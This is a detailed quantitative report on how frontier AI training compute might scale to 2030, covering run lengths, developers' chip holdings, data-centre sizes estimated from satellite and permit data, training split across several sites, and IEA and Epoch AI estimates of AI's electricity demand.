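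**best length = 1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months**

Since 2020, training runs for the largest language models have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and on that trend they reach the limit around May 2027. The 90% interval is wide, from August 2025 to September 2029, largely because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improved twofold a year instead of threefold, the best length would be about 12 months, and if they improved sixfold, it would be under 6 months.

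A developer with a good reason could train past this limit, since by the same formula a full-year run achieves only 6% less than a run of the ideal length. But a four-month run already achieves about 80% of the best possible result. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 each took about three months, Grok 3 perhaps four, and Falcon-180B, the longest disclosed run among recent large models, took six. Developers under pressure to release new models every few months have little to gain from extending their runs to nine months, so runs could stop lengthening well before the calculated limit.

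If training runs stop getting longer, their total compute can grow only by using more computing power at once. Multiplying the growth in chip numbers by the growth in chip speed since 2018 suggests that this power has grown 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates how large each run since 2020 would have been if it had lasted exactly a year, and finds growth of 3.2 times a year. That estimate is based on 19 models and has a 90% interval of 2.3 to 4.3.

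Training compute can therefore reasonably be expected to grow 2.5 to 3 times a year once runs reach their full length, unless developers compensate with more hardware. To keep total growth at four times a year with chips improving at the historical rate, they would have to use 2.8 times as many chips each year, up from 1.7. They could do this by giving each run a larger share of the world's computing power, which is itself growing about 2.5 times a year, but that share cannot rise indefinitely.

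If the compute used in training runs grows fourfold a year until May 2027 and threefold a year after that, it reaches 2×10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030. If growth slows to 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, it reaches that level in early 2031.

### Power per run

The power needed for frontier training runs has grown more slowly than the computation they use. GPT-4's cluster drew about 22 MW and Grok 3's about 150 MW. EPRI and Epoch AI found that peak power for the largest models grew by a factor of 2.2 a year from 2018 to 2025. Their August 2025 white paper projects that the largest run will need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

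The white paper produces the forecast by dividing growth in computation by growth in chip efficiency and run length. Efficiency is better measured than run length. Among nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, computing per watt improved 40% a year. A broader study of 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023 found 26%. Evidence from recent chips is mixed. Nvidia's B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, or about 27% a year, while Google improved its TPU's efficiency by 67% in just over a year. The white paper uses the average of the 40% and 26% rates, 33%, as its low case. Its high case, 52%, adds a one-time doubling from the switch to 8-bit arithmetic, spread over five years.

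For run length, the white paper assumes growth of only 10–20% a year, well below the historical rate. At 15%, a 100-day run becomes a 200-day run by 2030. This assumption is the main reason that the forecast mostly exceeds the historical trend, as the arithmetic for the two extremes makes clear:

| | Computation | Chip efficiency | Run length | Resulting power growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest power growth | 4.2× | 1.52× | 1.2× | 2.3× a year |
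| Fastest power growth | 4.2× | 1.33× | 1.1× | 2.9× a year |

In both rows, computation keeps growing 4.2-fold a year even though runs are no longer lengthening as fast, so developers would need bigger clusters to make up the difference. EPRI acknowledges that they might instead accept slower growth in computation, in which case power would grow more slowly too. If computation tripled each year, run length stayed constant and chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, power would grow only 2.1-fold a year. The lower half of the 4–16 GW range therefore seems more likely than the upper half.

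Grok 4's electricity use supports the same conclusion. At the same energy per operation, a run 400 times as large would use 124 TWh, or an average of 26 GW over 200 days. Five years of efficiency gains at 33% to 52% a year would reduce that average to 3 to 6 GW. Epoch AI assumes that average draw during training is about three-quarters of the peak, so the benchmark run would need a connection of roughly 4 to 8 GW.

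These numbers describe what developers would need if past trends continued, and they are not evidence that the power will be available. Epoch AI notes that the forecast did not model in detail the limits on supplying electricity. According to the white paper, it is unclear whether a 10 GW run is feasible by 2030, even spread over several sites. Ostrovsky's July 2026 statement that frontier training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade also assumed that the trends would continue.

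Efficiency gains could also slow. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes the past decade's savings to a 12-fold improvement in hardware efficiency, an 8-fold gain from coarser number formats and runs four times as long. Researchers are already testing 4-bit training, so number formats can't get much coarser.

### How much computing each developer has

A run can't use chips that its developer doesn't control. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing that the five best-equipped developers used at the end of 2025, including what they rented:

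| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate of OpenAI's chips is among the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data-centre capacity tripled from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024, then reached 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chip counts using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first result.

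The evidence on the other developers is weaker. Anthropic's figure relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, its rival, told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW, or three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and a surge late in the year could explain the difference, or the memo may have been wrong. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has a fair idea of what the parent company owns but has to guess how much goes to its frontier lab. Its range is between a third and two-thirds for Google, and between 33% and 80% for Meta.

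Together the five used about 6 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then running worldwide. OpenAI alone had about 11% of the world total, roughly half the one-fifth share that Epoch AI's 2024 study allowed a single developer. OpenAI's share has been rising. Its computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock about tripled in 2025. Its share can keep rising only as long as its spending grows faster than the industry's.

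### How much of it goes into final runs

Developers also need chips to serve their users. OpenAI divided its computing about equally between inference and research in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most of the research half goes to experiments, unreleased models and generating training data.

Few companies publish enough to measure what share of their research computing goes to final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) combines an earlier estimate for OpenAI with figures that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each company's released models, converted it to dollars at typical rental prices, and divided by the company's total spending on research computing.

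| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, whose plausible cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, its share falls to about 12%. These shares are of spending, and because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP. A quarter is a generous working assumption for the final runs' share.

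Applied to OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025, these shares give:

**1.74 million × 50% × 25% ≈ 218,000 H100-equivalents**

That many chips, running for a year at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, perform about 2.7×10²⁷ FLOP. In 8-bit they might do twice as much. If final runs got only a tenth of research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, the total would be 1.1×10²⁷.

This is the allowance for all of OpenAI's final runs in a year, enough for about five runs the size of Grok 4. To put it all into one model, OpenAI could devote every research chip, or half the company's computing, to the run for three months. In 2025, You told Transformer that the same commitment "would be pretty irresponsible".

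The allowance for final runs grows with the number of chips. If OpenAI's computing quadruples again in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, final runs that year could total about 6×10²⁷ FLOP. A single run on the long-term trend would use 3.6×10²⁷ FLOP, or 60% of that total. At the 2024 share of a tenth, the run would exceed the allowance. A developer could therefore have stayed on the trend through 2026 only by giving its largest run an unusually large share of its research computing.

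A developer that gives the same half of its computing to research, and the same quarter of that to final runs, would need about 127 million H100-equivalents to complete the 2030 benchmark run within a year in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 64 million in 8-bit. With 11% of the world's stock, it would have about 86 million at the end of 2029 if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, which is enough for the run in 8-bit but not in 16-bit. If the stock grows only 1.7-fold a year, it would have about 18 million. It could then complete the run only by giving it nearly all of its computing, for about five months in 8-bit or nearly eleven in 16-bit.

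## Satellite and permit surveys: the largest sites, and training across several of them

A training run normally uses chips in one place, but a developer's chips are spread across many buildings, often in several states. The size of the largest sites can therefore limit a run even when the developer has enough chips in total. Few owners publish the size of their sites, but Epoch AI estimates it for 99 AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements.

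### How analysts estimate a site's power and chips

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers can draw. At modern AI sites the equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, then estimates each unit's capacity with a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products:

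**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow stated in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

Permits also reveal plans that don't appear in satellite images. Data centres keep diesel generators for emergencies, and these need air-quality permits. The permit applications list the number and capacity of the generators, and often include blueprints of the whole site. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than they would need to run at full power.

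An owner's chip count is better evidence than cooling equipment. SpaceX's registration filing for its share sale gave such counts for Colossus 2, its AI subsidiary's newest site in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses them to reconstruct three stages of construction: 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips with 210 MW of server power, 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW, and at least 220,000 more GB300s with over 400 MW. These total 440,000 chips and 830 MW. Multiplying the server power by 1.14 to include computing equipment outside the AI servers gives 946 MW of IT power. Estimates based on the cooling equipment and the site's gas turbines were about 850 MW and 900 MW respectively, so the three methods agree to within about 11%.

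Most owners disclose much less, so Epoch AI has to estimate their chips from power. It assumes that a new building holds the chips its owner was buying one quarter earlier. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two TPU models.

### What the survey misses

The survey covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December, Epoch AI had raised the figure to 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI calculates the percentage by dividing the computing found at the sites by its own estimate of chips sold, so the survey can't be used to check that estimate independently.

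Many of the missing chips are probably in sites under 100 MW, which are harder to find. Because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, it is more likely to have found the largest one than its overall coverage suggests. It says it may have missed a large site outside the United States.

About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the other estimates available for comparison, but Epoch AI had already used those comparisons to adjust the model. Mistaking one type of cooler for another can cause a much larger error. The model once gave 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because Epoch AI had mistaken the building's air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

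Estimates of a site's computing capacity are less reliable than estimates of its power, because they also depend on which chips it holds. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that on 6 November Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, because it had concluded that the site held a different mix of chips. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

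Even a perfect estimate of a site's size gives only an upper limit on the training run it hosts. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, for example, and outsiders don't know how the three companies divide it.

### The record for a single site

The record for largest site has changed hands often since xAI opened its first Colossus site. Epoch AI published the following series in June 2026, except for the last row, which comes from its ranking at the end of November.

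| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected in June) | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million |
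| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.475 million |

Through May 2026, the record for computing doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. That rate rests on only ten observations, and Epoch AI got rates from 2.3 to 5.1 when it simulated their likely errors. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 shows that computing per watt grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, the same as the improvement in the chips themselves.

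In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Rival sites were due to reach only about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the next large increase in capacity depended on buildings opening in autumn 2027.

Colossus 2 has since broken its own record. On 27 November, Epoch AI estimated its power at 946 MW, below New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, though Colossus 2 had more computing capacity. Three days later the estimate was 1,246 MW. The 300 MW increase is about half the growth Epoch AI had projected for February 2027, although some of it may be a correction rather than new chips. At 1.475 million H100-equivalents, the site is almost exactly on the June trend line.

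### Which plans for 2027 and 2028 have slipped

Three planned sites were supposed to keep the record near that trend line. All three have run into trouble of some kind.

| Site | Projection in June 2026 | Latest projection |
|---|---|---|
| Goodnight, Texas (Google) | 2.0 million by October 2027 | Unchanged, but first building six months late |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa (possibly Meta) | 3.5 million by November 2027 | 2.25 million by November 2027 |
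| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 3.7 million by January 2028 | 2.8 million by end of 2028, 5.2 million by end of 2029 |

The first building at Goodnight was due to open in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026), updated in July, moved that opening to December and the second building's to February 2027. It kept the date for the full site at October 2027, which looks optimistic because nearly 90% of the site's computing would have to arrive in that one month. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects and got Google to confirm Google's role in the site, expects the first phase to be complete in 2027.

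Cedar Rapids has kept roughly to its timetable. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026) moved the first phase back only six weeks, to the end of December 2026. In October the chillers were in place, but the number of vehicles parked outside suggested that workers were still testing the equipment. Epoch AI also lowered its projection of the full site's computing because it now expects the first three buildings to hold Nvidia's B300 instead of the much faster Rubin, not because a builder missed a deadline. Its changelog shows no matching cut in power.

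Hyperion has the most serious delay, and electricity seems to be the cause. By September 2026, Meta had finished three of nine buildings, and several others were close. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) nevertheless puts the opening at the end of 2028, when the local utility expects to finish two gas plants totaling 1,508 MW. Another plant is due in 2029. The buildings could therefore be ready a year or more before they have full power.

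Sites due in 2026 have done somewhat better. Oracle's Abilene site in Texas, built for OpenAI, passed a million H100-equivalents on 1 November, the date projected in June. New Carlisle reached its June target in October. Meta's Prometheus was due to reach a million by October but had 770,000 at the end of November. Abilene's exact match is somewhat suspect, because a program generates Epoch AI's changelog from the dataset and might count a site as open simply because its projected date has passed.

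The delays matter for the largest run a developer could do at one site. If Hyperion had opened on the June schedule, 3.7 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 40% utilisation would have performed:

**3.7×10⁶ × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64×10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.3×10²⁸ FLOP**

If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year from Grok 4, a frontier run will require 1.6×10²⁸ FLOP by January 2028. On current plans, the largest site that month will be Cedar Rapids, whose 2.25 million H100-equivalents would perform about 7.8×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, roughly half that amount. Either training in 8-bit arithmetic or running for 200 days could make up the difference.

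Microsoft may restore part of the lost growth a few months later. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's projections for other sites imply about 1,140 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the B300 and 2,540 for Rubin. If a third of Fairwater's power goes to chips like the B300 and the rest to Rubin, the site would hold about 4.7 million H100-equivalents. The computing capacity of the largest site would then have grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year from November 2026, well below the factor of 3.3 a year over the past two years.

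### An earlier extrapolation to 2030

The longest record of large sites, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), starts in 2019 and covers about 500 systems, with data from company announcements, published rankings and web searches. It includes any system found with at least 1% of the leading system's performance at the time, and estimates that the dataset captures 10–20% of the world's total. Its trend lines use only the 57 systems that ranked in the top ten when they opened.

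The performance of those leading systems grew 2.5 times a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6 times a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year and power 2.0 times. Extending the trends to June 2030 gives a leading system with 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 9 GW. Its speed would be 2×10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, equal to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI gave the same number of H100s for the benchmark run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the system would complete that run in about 290 days in 16-bit arithmetic, or half that in 8-bit.

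Companies have so far built faster than those trends. The second column applies the study's growth rates to Colossus 1, the leading system in March 2025.

| | Trend for November 2026 | Colossus 2, November 2026 | Extrapolation to June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 455,000 | about 580,000 | 2 million |
| H100-equivalents | 1.0 million | 1.475 million | 20 million |
| Hardware cost | $22 billion | about $32 billion | $200 billion |
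| Site power | 1.0 GW | at least 1.5 GW | 9 GW |

(The chip count for Colossus 2 assumes that it still uses only Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The hardware cost uses Epoch AI's general figure of $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power.)

From here, the record would need to grow only about 2.1 times a year to reach 20 million H100-equivalents by June 2030. This may not require chips better than Rubin. Epoch AI's projection for Cedar Rapids implies that each Rubin counts as almost 9 H100s and needs about 3.5 kilowatts of IT power. Two million Rubins would therefore equal nearly 18 million H100s and need 7 GW of IT power, or 8 to 9 GW for the whole site. These figures are close to the 2025 extrapolation, though they are based on 8-bit speed and the study used 16-bit.

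No known project is that large. Hyperion's 2.06 GW of IT power at the end of 2029 is less than a third of what 2 million Rubins would need. Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint, and Hyperion's delay fits that view. Meta plans to expand the site to 5 GW of IT capacity, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. A site of that size filled with Rubins could finish the benchmark run in about 230 days of 8-bit training.

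The survey includes no 7 GW project, which is only weak evidence against one in 2030. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, so the survey covers at most the next two or three years. Companies have taken some of the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. A developer could start construction in early 2028 and still open by 2030 if it had arranged the electricity well before then.

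### China's largest sites

Chinese sites are far smaller. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). To judge which buildings were running, analysts looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images.

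In early November, Epoch AI put Horinger's computing at 7% of Colossus 2's. That share falls to 5.5% with the later estimate for Colossus 2. Horinger has a larger share of Colossus 2's IT power, 14%, because Huawei's chips deliver only about 40% as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2's chips. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy all of Horinger for about six months at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

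Huawei plans to add two more buildings at Horinger, which would bring the campus to about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has more computing power than Horinger, and Epoch AI estimated that it already had 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. Even that is less than a tenth of Colossus 2, so a Chinese developer that wanted to match the largest American runs with domestic sites would have to combine many of them.

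### Splitting one run between distant sites

American developers may also have to combine sites to reach the benchmark. At the size projected for the end of 2029, Hyperion alone would need about 550 days for 2×10²⁹ FLOP, even in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. Adding Prometheus at its present size and Cedar Rapids, if that site is Meta's, would bring the total to 8.3 million H100-equivalents and cut the time to about 350 days. That is still longer than the 8.6 months (about 260 days) that Epoch AI calculated as the best length for a run, and Meta would have to devote all three sites to it.

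Training is well suited to this kind of division. Developers split the training data into batches and adjust the model's parameters once per batch. Each site can hold a copy of the model and process its own part of the batch. This produces a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the error. The sites need to exchange only their gradients, which they average to make the same adjustment to every copy before starting the next batch.

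Distance slows the exchange, but not enough to matter. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre linking major data centres across the United States. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each exchange needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would therefore have time for about 240 million exchanges. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model would train on about 1.4×10¹⁶ tokens. Under the Chinchilla scaling law of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a run of 6×10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the benchmark. The batch size is uncertain because it comes from speculation about GPT-4, but the conclusion would hold even if it were far too high.

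Link capacity is a tighter limit, because a larger model has a larger gradient to send. At 8 bits per parameter, the gradient of a 16-trillion-parameter model is 128 terabits, and the sites have to send it twice in each exchange. A single modern network switch carries 51.2 terabits per second, so one exchange takes about five seconds. At that rate, the largest run possible in 300 days is about 3×10²⁸ FLOP.

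Developers can install many switches side by side. Epoch AI thought 8 to 32 switches per pair of sites were achievable, each carrying 380 to 850 terabits per second by the end of the decade. Its overall estimate was 4 to 20 petabits (thousands of terabits) per second, which would allow runs of 3×10²⁹ to 2×10³¹ FLOP. Even the smallest of these runs would exceed the benchmark. More fibre would also cost little compared with the chips it connects.

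The same assumptions give the link capacity needed for the benchmark run, which would train a model of about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens in about 13.6 million batches. To finish in 200 days, the sites would have to complete a data exchange every 1.3 seconds. If the chips can keep computing while the data travels, this requires about 560 terabits per second, the combined capacity of eleven switches of a kind already on sale in 2024.

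That figure could be too low for current models. The calculation assumes the model uses every parameter for every token, but most large models don't. They have many more parameters for the same amount of computation, and the sites have to exchange gradients for all of them. With ten times as many parameters, the benchmark run would need roughly 5.6 petabits per second, which is within Epoch AI's range for 2030 rather than well below it.

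Sites could reduce the traffic by exchanging results less often. If each site processed 100 batches between exchanges, the links would carry about a hundredth as much data. But the copies of the model would diverge in the meantime, and averaging them can make training less effective. Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across sites, because a distant site can use a recent copy of the model to attempt tasks and send back only text.

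Practical experience with such runs is limited. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres, but it is unclear how far apart they were. In June 2026, Epoch AI said that training across several campuses was uncommon and that developers had demonstrated it only below frontier scale. The calculations give good reason to think that a developer could link three or four gigawatt-scale sites for one run, but no public record shows that anyone has done so.

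## Electricity statistics and demand models: AI's share of the world's power

Colossus 2 needs more than a gigawatt. That is a heavy load for one city's grid but a tiny part of the world's electricity use, which averaged about 3,300 GW in 2025. Electricity statistics mainly show whether the world generates enough power for AI, and they reveal much less about whether utilities can deliver it to particular sites. The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy data. Its central forecast for 2030 is far lower than some forecasts based on chip sales.

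### Why no meter reads "AI electricity"

An electricity meter records a data centre's total use, which may include training a model, answering chatbot users and storing a bank's records. Most national statistics don't separate data centres from other buildings, and the IEA counts them in the buildings sector, along with homes, shops and offices. Ireland is an exception, because its statistics office publishes data centres' metered use. They take about 20% of the country's metered supply, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, but even the Irish figures don't show how much of that is for AI.

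Company reports supply only some of the missing data. The IEA (2026) found that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of its estimate for all data centres that year. It had to estimate Amazon's use from figures on water use.

Estimates of past consumption are uncertain too. The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) calls the historical data "quite patchy and uncertain" and estimates that data centres used between 0.9% and 1.3% of the world's electricity in 2022. The top of that range is more than 40% above the bottom.

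### How the IEA builds its estimate

With so few meter readings to use, the IEA starts from equipment. It takes market-research firms' figures on how many servers manufacturers have shipped and works out how many are installed. It then estimates how hard they run, using scientific literature and other outside data, and finally adds the electricity for cooling and other supporting equipment. In simplified form:

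**electricity use = installed servers × rated power per server × load factor × hours × overhead**

By this formula, 1 GW of AI servers with a 70% load factor and 20% added for cooling and power losses would use about 7.4 TWh a year. The overhead varies widely between sites. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025), cooling takes about 7% of the electricity at an efficient hyperscale data centre and over 30% at a less efficient company-owned one.

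To forecast demand over the next five years, the IEA uses the IT industry's shipment projections in place of past shipments. An advantage over counting announced projects is that data centres without servers add nothing to the total. But the forecast can be no more accurate than the shipment projections, and any error in the load factor changes the result proportionally.

The IEA divides its total for data-centre electricity use both by equipment and by building, and the two divisions are easy to confuse. The division by equipment separates servers with accelerators from conventional servers. The division by building separates out "AI-focused" data centres, which have large numbers of accelerated servers. The figure for these data centres includes all electricity used on the site, but excludes accelerators in ordinary data centres.

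### What data centres use now

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity. According to the IEA, they used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more, and consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50%. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centres' share was 1.7%.

AI-focused sites used much less electricity than data centres as a whole. The IEA expects their consumption to slightly more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh, which implies about 150 TWh in 2025, or 0.5% of world electricity. That is about 50 TWh more than in 2024, an increase that made up around 70% of the growth in data-centre consumption in 2025.

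Data-centre electricity use is concentrated in the United States, which had 45% of the world total in 2024, China (25%) and Europe (15%), according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in a December 2024 report for the US Department of Energy that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023. If the US share of world data-centre consumption stayed at 45%, US data centres used about 220 TWh in 2025. The IEA's growth forecasts imply total US consumption of roughly 4,200 TWh that year, so data centres' share of US electricity would have risen to just over 5%. Ostrovsky notes that AI alone accounts for only a few percent, compared with 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting.

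State figures vary much more. Data centres take 25% of the electricity in Virginia and over 10% in five other states.

### The count from chips

Epoch AI estimated AI's power needs from its database of chip sales rather than from electricity statistics. It multiplied the number of each type of chip sold by the chip's rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and power distribution. It concluded that all the chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW.

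If 30 GW of equipment ran at full power for a year, it would use 263 TWh, about 75% more than the 150 TWh implied by the IEA's projection. But Epoch AI's 30 GW is the capacity at the end of 2025, while the IEA's figure is the electricity used during that year. Three corrections make the two figures more comparable.

The first adjustment is for growth during the year. Data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling annually, so capacity probably rose from about 15 GW to 30 GW in 2025 and averaged about 22 GW. The second is for the delay between sale and use, assumed to be three months. The third is for the load factor, again assumed to be 70%.

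| Chips sold by the end of 2025 | Average power | Energy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All running flat out | 30 GW | 263 TWh |
| Averaged over 2025 | 21.6 GW | 190 TWh |
| Starting one quarter after sale | 18.2 GW | 159 TWh |
| At a 70% load factor | 12.7 GW | 112 TWh |

The estimate from the chip count is now about 25% below the IEA's figure. With a delay of two quarters instead of one, the estimate would be only 94 TWh.

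Definitions probably explain some of the remaining difference. AI-focused sites also contain conventional servers and storage, and Epoch AI's total leaves out chips sold before 2022, though it thinks they make little difference. Accelerators in ordinary data centres have the opposite effect, because Epoch AI counts them and the IEA's AI-focused category doesn't. The multiplier of 2.5 is uncertain too, because Epoch AI based it on data centres that use one Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72, and applied it to every chip.

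The two estimates agree to within about a third, which is reasonable for figures this uncertain and gives some reason to trust the order of magnitude. But both depend on counts of hardware leaving the factory, so neither shows how much electricity the hardware draws once installed.

### The IEA's projection for 2030

The IEA's central forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 has changed little. It was 945 TWh in April 2025 and 950 TWh a year later. In November 2026 the IEA raised it to about 1,000 TWh, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). Part of the last increase may come from a change of scenario. The earlier figures are from the IEA's "Base Case" for data centres, while *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) attributes the new one to the Stated Policies Scenario, which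 covers the whole energy system.

The IEA expects the world to use 33,600 TWh of electricity in 2030, so 1,000 TWh would be 3.0% of the total. That forecast started from an estimate of 28,200 TWh for 2025, which the IEA has since raised to 28,600 TWh. At the same growth rate of 3.6% a year, the 2030 total would be about 34,100 TWh and the share would be 2.9%.

Of the 950 TWh in the April 2026 forecast, AI-focused sites account for 465 TWh, or 1.4% of world electricity. Their consumption would grow by about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025, mainly because the IEA makes a cautious assumption about chips. Following industry projections, it expects annual accelerator shipments to grow by only 17% a year, reaching 2.2 times their 2025 level in 2030.

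Recent growth has been much faster than that. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that the capacity of "AI factories", its name for cutting-edge AI data centres, more than tripled in 18 months, or about doubled each year. The IEA still kept its forecast almost unchanged because it expects shortages of memory, electrical equipment and grid connections to hold back construction for several years. It acknowledges that booming investment and longer lists of planned projects would seem to call for a higher forecast.

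The IEA also publishes a high case, called Lift-Off, in which AI spreads faster and suppliers overcome the shortages. In the 2025 version, data centres' consumption tripled by 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. The cases diverged more after 2030, and by 2035 they ranged from about 700 TWh if AI adoption disappoints to over 1,700 TWh in Lift-Off. The 2026 update moved Lift-Off closer to the Base Case in the near term.

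The IEA's Base Case forecast for server shipments is hard to reconcile with its forecast for electricity use. The IEA expects manufacturers to ship about 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, before cooling. If accelerator shipments grow 2.2-fold from 2025 to 2030 and power per accelerator stays constant, the 2025 figure was about 9 GW, and a steady rise would add 78 GW of servers from 2026 to 2030. At a 70% load factor, with 20% more for overhead, those servers would use more than 500 TWh a year by 2030, even allowing for the ones that arrive partway through that year. Yet the IEA expects annual consumption at AI-focused sites to rise by only about 310 TWh.

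The difference could come from old servers being retired, from accelerators in sites that the IEA doesn't class as AI-focused, or from a lower load factor. Whatever the cause, the Base Case seems to involve considerably more AI hardware than one would infer from its electricity figure. Using 465 TWh in a year means drawing 53 GW on average, which is not the same as the capacity that developers will have built.

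### Higher forecasts, and what separates them

Other forecasts put AI's power needs in 2030 several times higher. Ostrovsky writes that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. RAND, a US research institute, projected in January 2025 that AI data centres worldwide could need 327 GW by 2030 if chip supply kept growing exponentially. If capacity doubled every year from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would reach 480 GW at the end of 2029.

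The two growth paths for the world's chip stock, at 2.5 and 1.7 times a year, give two more estimates. If computing per watt improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the power needed grows by a factor of 1.79 a year on the faster path and 1.21 on the slower one. Starting from 30 GW, it would reach about 305 GW or 65 GW, respectively, by the end of 2029.

| Forecast for about 2030 | Capacity | Energy if run flat out | Share of world electricity | Share at 70% load factor |
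|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower chip path | 65 GW | 569 TWh | 1.7% | 1.2% |
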